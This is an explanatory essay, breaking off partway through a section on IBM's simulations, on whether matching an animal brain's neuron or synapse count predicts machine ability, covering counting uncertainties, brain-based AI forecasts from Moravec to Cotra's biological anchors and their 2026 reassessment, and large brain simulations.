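# Brain size and machine ability: what matching neuron, synapse or parameter counts shows

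## What is counted in a brain and in a machine

Engineers, forecasters and journalists often describe a computer by the animal whose brain it matches in size, and people have made such comparisons since the 1980s. They compare the number of neurons or connections in a fly, a cat or a human with the number of corresponding parts in the machine. They usually imply that a machine with as many parts as a cat's brain should be able to do, now or soon, about what a cat can do. This inference from size to ability is the size argument. Its strength depends first on what the parts are and how well they have been counted.

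### Neurons, synapses, units and parameters

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It holds a small voltage across its membrane, which other cells can raise or lower. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that travels along a fibre to other neurons. The spikes from a given cell are much alike, so most of the information lies in their number and timing.

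A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, an arriving spike makes the sending side release a chemical, which crosses a narrow gap and raises or lowers the voltage on the other side. Anatomists using an electron microscope recognise a synapse by the packets of chemical on the sending side, the gap, and dense patches on the two facing membranes, according to *Three-dimensional distribution of cortical synapses*. Synapses differ in strength, which is the size of the voltage change they cause, and their strength changes with activity. Neuroscientists call this change plasticity and take it to be the basis of learning. A synapse count leaves out strength and plasticity, and it counts large and small synapses equally. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, measured nearly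 12,000 excitatory synapses in mouse tissue and found many small ones and a long tail of large ones.

Artificial neural networks borrow this scheme in a much simplified form. An artificial unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the constant b are the unit's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A unit with 1,000 inputs has 1,001 parameters. Each time the unit runs, each weight requires two arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training compute is the total number of operations performed during training. Parameters and operations don't always rise together, because a network can use the same parameter many times on a single input, and a developer can train a small network for a very long time.

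The usual comparison matches an artificial neural network's units to neurons and its parameters to synapses, because a weight, like the strength of a synapse, sets how strongly one unit or neuron affects another. Researchers disagree about how many parameters one synapse is equivalent to.

### The point neuron

Large simulations of brains mostly use something between the living cell and the artificial unit. A point neuron reduces the cell to one or a few equations, as if it had no extent in space. The best-known version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has a single equation and a rule:

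τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R I(t)

V is the cell's voltage, V₀ its resting value, I(t) the current coming in through the synapses at time t, R the membrane's electrical resistance, and τ a time constant that sets how fast the voltage returns to rest. Whenever V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V to a lower value.

Suppose a neuron's firing threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, its time constant τ is 20 milliseconds, and each arriving spike raises the voltage by 1 millivolt. Fifteen spikes arriving together make the neuron fire. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the voltage never rises more than about 2.5 millivolts above rest, because charge leaks away between spikes.

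The equation includes the weighted sum of inputs, the gradual decay of old inputs, and the all-or-nothing spike. It leaves out the branches on which real synapses sit, and any effect of a synapse's position on a branch. It also leaves out the cell's detailed chemistry and the substances that alter the behaviour of whole brain regions at once. The model has plasticity only if the modeller adds a separate rule for changing synaptic strengths. A network of such neurons, which communicate by brief pulses, is called a spiking network. Two spiking networks with the same number of neurons can differ greatly in how much of the brain's biology they model.

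### How firm the animal counts are

Anatomists have counted neurons one by one only in very small nervous systems, and even there the totals depend on the counting rules. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents a connectome of a female fruit fly, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. It has 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them, although software had detected about 130 million synapses in images of the whole brain. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports 2.7 million connections from the same map, because it counts a pair of neurons as connected only if the number of synapses between them passes a cut-off.

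The map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male*, by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), has 166,691 neurons. It has 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites, since one sending site in a fly typically serves several receivers. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports 125 million synaptic connections for the same map. The synapse count used to compare a fly with a machine could therefore be 46 million, 125 million or 312 million.

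To count the neurons in larger brains, and in some small ones, researchers dissolve the tissue with detergent, which leaves a suspension of cell nuclei. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes the method. Researchers shake the liquid until it is uniform, count the nuclei in a small sample, stain them to see what fraction came from neurons, and scale the count up to the full volume. The stain misses a few kinds of neuron. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, used a variant of the method on fruit flies and got about 199,000 neurons, about 60,000 more than the female wiring map contains. Part of any such gap may be real variation between animals. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared two fly brains and found that the most common cell type in a centre for learning was almost twice as numerous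 in one as in the other.

The figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues, who dissolved the brains of four men and found between 79 and 95 billion neurons in each. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) calculates that so small a sample puts the average for men anywhere from 73 to 99 billion, at 95 per cent confidence. The only other whole-brain count Goriely could find, of five elderly women, gave an average between 61 and 73 billion. The two ranges meet only at 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Among the five women, the lightest brain (1,014 grams) had more neurons than the heaviest (1,403 grams), 72 billion compared with 63 billion.

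Roberto Lent, whose group made the count of the five women, defended the usual number in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). Lent pointed to the difficulty of working with human brains after death and recommended caution in using such estimates. The older method of counting cells in sampled slices gives the number some support. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* describes the 2009 result, excluding the cerebellum, as within the normal range. The dispute matters little for a comparison with a machine, because an error of a third is small beside the uncertainty in synapses.

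The elephant's total comes from a single adult male. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the animal had 257 billion neurons, 97.5 per cent of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Elephants, like birds and bees, are therefore useful for testing any link between neuron number and ability.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | How firm the figures are |
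|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 7,500 to 10,000 | Exact neuron count; synapse total varies with the source |
| Fruit fly (brain) | 139,255 in the female wiring map; about 199,000 from dissolved brains | 54.5 million between mapped neurons; about 130 million detected | The two methods disagree on neurons by 43 per cent |
| Honeybee | about 610,000 to 960,000 | about 1 billion | Few direct counts; synapse figure good to a power of ten at best |
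| Mouse | 71 to 75 million | about 89 billion in the neocortex; often put at 1 trillion for the whole brain | Neurons fairly firm; whole-brain synapse figure doubtful |
| Cat | about 760 million | about 10 trillion | Rough; the synapse figure is a round power of ten |
| Macaque | 3.4 to 6.4 billion | no established total | The range covers three species of macaque |
| Human | 61 to 99 billion; usual figure 86 billion | 100 trillion to several hundred trillion | Neurons from nine brains; synapses by extrapolation |
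| African elephant | 257 billion | no established total | One animal |

The spread for the honeybee is unsurprising because researchers have rarely related the volume of insect brain tissue to actual cell numbers, as Barrett and Godfrey (2026) note in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*. The mouse better illustrates how unreliable published counts can be. *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* multiplies a measured density of 0.72 synapses per cubic micrometre by the volume of the neocortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, and gets 89 billion synapses. Reference lists often give a trillion for the whole mouse brain, eleven times as many. The same lists give only about 450 billion for the rat, which has nearly three times as many neurons as a mouse. At least one of these numbers is almost certainly far off.

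### Why human synapse estimates differ so much

In September 2026 Gawrylewski, in *The brain, solved* in *Scientific American*, still gave the round figure of "some 100 trillion synapses" for the human brain. Other estimates go as high as several times that. No one has counted them all, and no one could with present microscopes. Santuy and colleagues identified 10,460 synapses in their mouse samples, and the tissue they searched would fit in a cube 17 micrometres on a side, well under the width of a hair. Researchers estimate the total for a whole brain by multiplying up from such samples, and each factor they use is uncertain.

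One way to estimate the number of synapses in a brain is to multiply synapse density by volume. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in one region of human cortex and cites 0.49 for another. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 0.66 throughout. For the same volume, the highest density gives about 60 per cent more synapses than the lowest.

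The other method multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each. The neuron count alone varies widely. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies of the human cerebral cortex, with individual values from 7.2 to 32 billion. A common choice is 20 billion cortical neurons with 7,000 synapses each, which gives 140 trillion synapses. Textbook figures for the cortex, collected in AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, range from 60 to 240 trillion.

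Good synapse densities are lacking for the whole brain, so AI Impacts scaled up from the neocortex, which it put at about 80 per cent of the brain's volume but only 44 per cent of its energy use. The whole brain would have about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if synapses are proportional to volume, or about 2.3 times as many if they are proportional to energy use. A count of 140 trillion for the neocortex therefore gives 180 to 320 trillion for the whole brain. By this estimate, the popular figure of 100 trillion is too low even for the cortex.

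Some of the highest synapse counts appear to be mistakes. Multiplying 7,000 synapses by 100 billion neurons (the older round figure) gives 700 trillion, but 7,000 was an average for the neocortex, and most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a handful of synapses each. The definition of "synapses per neuron" can also change the total by a factor of two. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron because each synapse belongs to a sender and a receiver and would otherwise be counted twice. This is right only if "synapses per neuron" includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, rather than incoming ones alone, and sources do not always specify which.

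### The size argument and its three readings

Written out, the size argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain of some animal has N parts.
2. That animal can do X.
3. A machine has N parts, or will have them by some date.
4. So the machine can do X, or will by that date.

The conclusion needs a further premise connecting N parts with X. Premises 1 and 3 must also use "part" in the same sense, which is difficult to ensure. An artificial weight joins a pair of units, so its nearest equivalent in the fly may be a connection between a pair of neurons rather than a single synapse. The female map has 2.7 million such connections and 54.5 million synapses, so the choice changes the size of a "fly-sized" network by a factor of about twenty.

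The missing premise could be any of three claims. The strongest is that a matched count is sufficient, so that anything with N parts can do X. A single failure refutes this claim, and an anaesthetised cat provides one, since it has as many neurons as a hunting cat but cannot hunt. Another claim is that the count is necessary, so that nothing with fewer than N parts can do X. Anyone who argues that machines will stay below human ability until they reach human size relies on this claim. A single smaller system that can do X would refute it.

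The most modest claim is that the count helps to predict ability. A few exceptions would not refute it, and testing it requires comparing many systems while accounting for their other differences. Child development seems to be one such exception. AI Impacts quotes an estimate, with reservations about the passage it comes from, that a three-year-old has about 1,000 trillion synapses and an adult has 100 to 500 trillion. If that is even roughly right, the number of synapses falls by half or more during the years in which a child learns most of what an adult can do.

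### What a count can and cannot fix

Counting a network's parts gives only limited information about its ability, because networks with the same number of parts can compute different functions. For example, a single unit might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and fire when their weighted sum exceeds a threshold. If both weights are 1, the sum is 0, 1 or 2. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit fires only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical function AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires when at least one input is 1, which is OR.

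No choice of weights and threshold makes this unit compute exclusive-or, which requires it to fire only when exactly one input is on. For the unit not to fire when both inputs are off, its threshold θ must be zero or more. For it to fire when either input is on alone, each weight must be greater than θ. The two weights then add up to more than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

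A threshold unit with two on-off inputs can compute fourteen of the sixteen possible functions of those inputs. Its capacity is the set of functions it could compute under some setting of its weights and threshold. Its capability is what it can be shown to do with its current settings, which is one of those fourteen functions. Counting its parts rules out two functions but doesn't show which of the other fourteen it computes. In a trained network, that depends on the training.

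Adding units does extend what a network can compute. For example, three units can compute exclusive-or. One computes OR, another computes AND, and both feed into a third with a threshold of 0.5, which gives the OR signal a weight of 1 and the AND signal a weight of −1. The third unit then fires when at least one input is on but not both. If those two weights are swapped, it never fires, even though the network still has the same number of units and the same list of weights. Researchers make a similar comparison in larger networks using a shuffled control, which has the same counts as the original but has its connections or weights rearranged at random. Comparing the two shows how much of a behaviour depends on the arrangement.

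Exclusive-or shows that some abilities need a minimum number of units of this type. A different type of unit, which fires only when its sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5, computes exclusive-or by itself with both weights at 1. A minimum established for one kind of part therefore does not carry over to another, and living neurons, point neurons and artificial units are different kinds.

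## Forecasts that date machine intelligence by brain size, 1988 to 2026

A count of neurons or synapses gives no date by itself. A forecaster first turns it into a number of operations per second, so as to compare the brain with a computer, and then assumes a rate at which computers improve. Suppose a brain performs B operations per second, a computer at some chosen price performs M, and computers at that price double in speed every d years. The computer matches the brain after

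d × log₂(B / M) years.

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, so errors in that estimate have little effect on it. With a doubling time of 18 months, an estimate ten times too high delays the predicted match by five years, and one a thousand times too high delays it by fifteen. The doubling time matters more because the whole wait is proportional to it.

### Moravec's retina and Kurzweil's connections

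Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used brain size to forecast the arrival of machine intelligence in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and revised the forecast in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The 1998 paper started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs already did some of the retina's work, so Moravec could compare the two to estimate how much computing power matches a given amount of nerve tissue.

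The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small patches of the image, ten times a second. Moravec knew from building robots that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec put the retina's processing at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he compared masses instead, using 1,500 grams for the brain and 0.02 grams for the retina's processing tissue. The ratio is 75,000, and he rounded the result up to the same 100 million MIPS.

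The estimate depends almost entirely on the scaling step, which assumes that a given volume of brain does as much computing as the same volume of retina. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by neurons would therefore give 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of the published figure. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explained that he had switched from neurons to volume because brain neurons are usually much larger than retinal ones. The cerebellum's many small cells weaken that reason, and the retina provides no measure of how much more computing a larger neuron does.

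Moravec offered computer chess as a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do that, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured that fraction. If Deep Blue had needed only 300,000 MIPS, one part in 300 would have sounded just as plausible, so the chess result hardly tests the estimate.

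The date also rests on an economic assumption. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the brain figure, but Moravec doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000. From the price trend, he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

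The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, multiplied the number of neurons by the connections on each and by the number of operations each connection performs per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's. Moravec assigned each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. He admitted this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he was estimating what an efficient program would need to do the combined job of a thousand or so neurons. Kurzweil assigned each neuron 200,000 operations per second, as if every connection were always busy. A typical neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second at most, and most neurons usually fire far more slowly.

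Kurzweil started from a Ricoh neural computer that processed 128 million connections per second, about 150 million times slower than the brain. He assumed that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, quadrupling total power, and calculated that computers would match the brain's speed in 2012. If he had assumed that total power would only double every 18 months, he would have gotten 2033. By 2001, he was using the same brain figure and predicting that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023.

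| Forecast | Basis of the brain figure | Operations per second | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | About ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | 2020 to 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | Connections and their rate of working | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2012, in a personal neural computer |
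| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | Before 2030, in a $1,000 computer |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Connections and their rate of working | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023, in a $1,000 computer |

Kurzweil and Moravec both thought that a machine would need more than large enough hardware to think. Kurzweil wrote that the organisation of the hardware matters at least as much as its capacity, and that a network must also learn, as people do for a couple of decades. He hoped to copy the organisation from brain scans. Moravec put more weight on hardware. He argued that AI researchers had worked with computers of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because cheaper chips had been used to make cheaper machines rather than faster ones. Once their computers got faster, programs could soon read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles.

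Moravec also wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that it would count against his view if robots still lacked some animal or human skill after their computers had become powerful enough to match the whole brain. Few forecasters of this kind have been so explicit. The test is hard to apply, because a missing skill might only mean that nobody has written the right program yet.

### Carlsmith's range

By 2020 the hardware was largely available. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to learn from the brain when advanced AI might arrive, and Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher on its staff, investigated the brain's computing power. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods of estimating it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

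Carlsmith gave most weight to the method of adding up the work of the brain's parts. For example, if each of 100 trillion synapses passes on one spike per second, and a computer needs ten operations to reproduce the effect of a spike, the total is 10¹⁵ operations per second, a twentieth of Kurzweil's figure. Carlsmith found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible by this method. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

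Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, because researchers do not know how much computing power it would take to reproduce everything the retina does, and the rest of the brain may work differently. Estimates from some recent network models of retinal neurons were higher than Moravec's, but Carlsmith considered them weak evidence.

These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough with the right software, which Carlsmith stressed might be very hard to create. In 2020 a $10,000 chip could perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second, Moravec's figure for the brain. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷, above the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, but no human-level program existed to run on it.

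Creating the software also takes computation, which the older forecasts mostly left out. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, built that cost into a forecast. Her draft report of 2020 estimates when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarises the approach as treating computing power as a key bottleneck. For most of the estimates, the cost of training has three factors:

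training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Nobody knew the values for a machine that did not exist, so Cotra took guesses from biology, which she called anchors.

For the lifetime anchor, she supposed that training a machine might take about as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so with Carlsmith's figure the raw total is

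10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

Cotra's own median for this anchor was much higher, about 10²⁸, because the things engineers build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She gave the anchor only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast.

Three more anchors assume an artificial network with roughly the brain's computing power. They take the number of training examples from scaling laws, which relate a network's performance to its parameters and data. They differ in how long the network has to act before it learns whether it did well, which is about a second for predicting the next word but might be years for running a business. Training computation is proportional to this time, so going from one-second to one-year examples multiplies the computation by more than 30 million, with no change in the size of the network.

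The genome anchor uses a much smaller network, with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (fewer than a billion). The idea is that the genome specifies a machine for learning rather than everything an adult knows. The network still needs a lot of training, because Cotra assumed that feedback on its actions would take years to arrive. For the evolution anchor, as Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, Cotra added up the computation done by all animals over evolutionary history, reasoning that a blind search of that size did produce human intelligence. Her median estimate was about 10⁴¹ operations.

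The raw lifetime figure and the evolution anchor are 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart, and Cotra's adjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁸ is still 13 orders below the evolution anchor. She spread 90 per cent of her probability over the six anchors and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were too low. After adding forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms, she estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, as Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors*.

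Cotra's scheme adds training to the size argument. In the scheme, a network as large as a brain can do nothing until someone trains it, and the length of the training examples affects the computing needed more than any dispute over the number of synapses. Like the size argument, the scheme assumes that the computing a brain uses, or that evolution used, is a guide to the computing engineers will need.

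### Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 1990s, attacked that assumption in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with partly invented versions of Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy. He argued that all of them had made the same mistake. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with the general range of human mental ability. Yudkowsky pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody infers that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He thought they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because so little is known about how either would produce intelligence.

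For example, he noted that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain can take only about a hundred steps in sequence during a quick act of perception. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can take a billion sequential steps every second. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one using the same total number of operations, but the reverse is not generally true. A good designer might therefore need fewer operations than the brain uses.

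Yudkowsky separated three quantities: the computing power available, the state of knowledge about how to build a mind, and the computing power needed at each state of knowledge. Only the first can be plotted neatly. Biology gives a single value for the third, the amount that evolution needed with its own methods. Because knowledge accumulates, Yudkowsky expected estimates of the computing power needed to be too high if they assumed the methods of the day, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

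Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on AI forecasting, had defended brain size as a milestone earlier in the same year, in an essay called *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. Kokotajlo rejected the common argument that the brain is too complex, mysterious and efficient for matching its size to matter. The brain's intricacy is little evidence for that, he argued, because evolution produces complex and efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would work. Birds are far more intricate than early aeroplanes, but people could build aeroplanes once engines delivered enough power for their weight. Kokotajlo suggested that, similarly, a simple network with a brain's size and a lifetime's training might be enough.

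The analogy answers the argument from complexity, but it gives weaker support for using the brain's size as the threshold. An engineer can calculate the engine power an aeroplane needs from its weight and drag, without studying birds. No comparable calculation gives the computing power a mind needs, and this is the curve Yudkowsky said was missing.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's report but still found it useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that if evolution found human intelligence with 10⁴¹ operations, engineers with that much computing power and better methods should probably manage it too. Yudkowsky had anticipated this in the dialogue. He argued that if the anchors are upper bounds, the middle of a distribution built from them is not a best guess,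 and the conclusion should be "earlier than this".

That criticism seems right, and it weakens the 2052 median more than the method. Yudkowsky's comparison with watts proves less than he wanted. Developers cannot make a model more capable just by supplying more electricity to the same chips, but since 2020 they have repeatedly improved models by using more operations in training. Computation is plainly related to ability, even if the amount the brain uses is a poor guide to the amount required.

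### The forecasts in December 2026

Scott Alexander, a blogger who had followed the dispute, revisited Cotra's report six years later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He judged that she had come close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast chips would get cheaper, and so had anticipated much of the boom in data centres. Her large error, in his account, was to assume that better algorithms would make each operation only about 30 per cent more effective every year. Alexander uses a later estimate from Epoch AI of 200 per cent, or a tripling. With all factors combined, effective training compute grew about 10.7 times a year, while she had expected 3.6.

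Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition networks by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she thought progress would be faster on a narrow benchmark than towards a transformative system. That adjustment went the wrong way, but even the original rate means a gain of only about 70 per cent a year. She had also warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

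*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives a still higher estimate, with algorithmic efficiency improving about sixfold a year. It uses a statistical method that, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, places models and tests on a common scale even when few models have been run on the same tests. Compounded over the six years from 2020, an annual gain of 30 per cent divides the compute needed for training by about 5, a tripling by about 730, and a sixfold gain by about 47,000.

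In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A reply to that post points out that the very largest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to algorithms, but still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research.

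10²⁶ operations is a hundred times Cotra's raw lifetime estimate and a hundredth of her adjusted one. But she stated her anchors in operations as used by the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison has to account for algorithmic progress since then. At her rate of progress, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 are equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2020, a twentieth of the adjusted lifetime anchor. At a sixfold annual gain, they are equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰, nearly five hundred times that anchor. Whether these models have passed the lifetime anchor, her lowest, therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is the least certain number in the calculation. Both conversions leave them far below the evolution anchor.

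Training compute is more closely related to ability than size is, but it still leaves much unexplained. Kaplan compared three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, as Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). They were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. OpenAI's o3, a model with extensive reinforcement learning, scored 149, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite being better at predicting text. The companies' test conditions differed, so the comparison within Anthropic's series is more reliable. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering.

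### Near the date for a different reason

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions with the record and put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model, which then predicted AGI in 2030. Alexander treats this as a considerable success for the approach, since 2030 is close to what many informed people now expect. But the corrected model and current opinion both draw on the same recent trends, and the expectation has not yet been borne out. By late 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but no machine yet had the full range of human mental abilities.

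Even if 2030 turns out to be right, that will be only weak evidence for the anchors. When effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, a forecaster who overestimated the necessary computation by a factor of 1,000 would be only about three years late. Alexander found that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with examples lasting hours to days barely changed the model's dates. He acknowledges that the average of the anchors may be reasonable by luck.

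Moravec's forecast has a similar difficulty. The price of computing followed his projection reasonably well. The chip that matched his brain figure cost about $10,000 in 2020, which left ten years for the price to fall tenfold. If AGI arrives around 2030, his date will look impressive. But he expected intelligence to follow when cheap personal machines reached the brain's speed, because he thought nobody would devote the largest computers to it. Companies have since done so. A home computer matching his brain figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second would need more than 30,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so it could not have trained a Claude model.

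Moravec foresaw part of this. His 1998 paper describes factories where supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would learn from large collections of examples and copy the results into many cheaper machines. Companies now train and distribute models in a similar way. His multiple of 1,000 was too small, because at 1,000 times the brain's speed the same training would still take about 32 years.

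Moravec's intermediate dates were less accurate. He expected that by 2010 there would be person-sized robots with 5,000-MIPS computers and the abilities of a lizard, which could dust, vacuum and take out the rubbish. Computers of that power were common by then, but robots that could do those chores were not. The vehicle that steered itself across most of the United States in 1995 used a 25-MIPS laptop, which had a quarter of the computing power he estimated for a housefly.

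## Supercomputer simulations announced by animal size, 2005 to 2023

Moravec and Kurzweil compared brains with computers on paper. From 2005, researchers could make the comparison by running a network with as many simplified neurons or synapses as some animal's brain. These simulations tested the size argument more directly than any forecast, because researchers could observe what a network of that size did.

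### One hundred billion neurons in 2005

On 27 October 2005 Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematician who studies spiking neurons, finished simulating a network the size of a human brain. It had 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion (10¹⁵) synapses, according to *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, a copy of the account on his website. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 ordinary processors, about 4.3 million times longer than a brain takes.

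Izhikevich's simulation represented a sheet of cortex 30 centimetres square and parts of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes signals to and from the cortex. It left out the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, so it matched the human total by using several times as many cortical neurons as a human brain has.

Even at one byte per synapse, a quadrillion synapses would fill 1,000 terabytes, far more memory than 27 processors had in 2005. Acamedia's *large brain simulations* describes the network as a simpler version of a smaller model by Izhikevich, Joseph Gally and Gerald Edelman, with the same anatomy but no plasticity. Without plasticity, synapses never change, so the network cannot learn, but a program can work out a neuron's connections from a fixed rule whenever it needs them instead of storing them. This was almost certainly the only practical method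 on a machine that small.

Izhikevich saw rhythms at frequencies found in real brains, and clusters of simulated neurons that switched between active and quiet states. He gave the network no task. According to Acamedia, the run provided a benchmark for the computing resources that a model the size of a human brain needs.

### From mouse to cat at IBM

Dharmendra Modha, a computer scientist at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California, led a series of simulations that kept their synapses in memory. His team's program, C2, used point neurons, and its synapses grew stronger or weaker depending on the relative timing of spikes in the two neurons they connected. C2 updated every neuron at each time step, usually a millisecond, but saved computation by updating a synapse only when one of its two neurons fired.

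Synapses still took up nearly all the machine's resources. Modha (2007), in *FAQs and Summary*, described the memory and computation involved in a rat-scale simulation with 55 million neurons and about 450 billion synapses. The computer's 8 terabytes of memory allowed about 16 bytes for each synapse. If each neuron fired once a second and had 8,000 targets, the machine would have to deliver about 450 billion messages and make about 900 billion synapse updates for each second of simulated time. Updating the neurons would take only 55 billion similar operations.

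| Date | IBM's description | Neurons | Synapses | Computer memory | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 40 per cent of a mouse | 8 million | 50 billion | 1 terabyte | 10 |
| April 2007 | Rat | 55 to 58 million | 442 to 461 billion | 8 terabytes | about 10 |
| March 2009 | 1 per cent of a human | 200 million | 2 trillion | 32 terabytes | 100 to 1,000 |
| November 2009 | Cat | 0.9 or 1.6 billion | about 9 trillion | 144 terabytes | 100 to 1,000 |
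| October 2012 | 10¹⁴ synapses | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,500 terabytes | 1,542 |

The animal named in each announcement reflected how much memory the computer had. The number of simulated synapses grew almost in proportion to memory, and the cat-scale simulation again used about 16 bytes per synapse. When TechNewsWorld asked how IBM had arrived at a scale between a cat's brain and a human's, Modha said it was the best the available supercomputer allowed.

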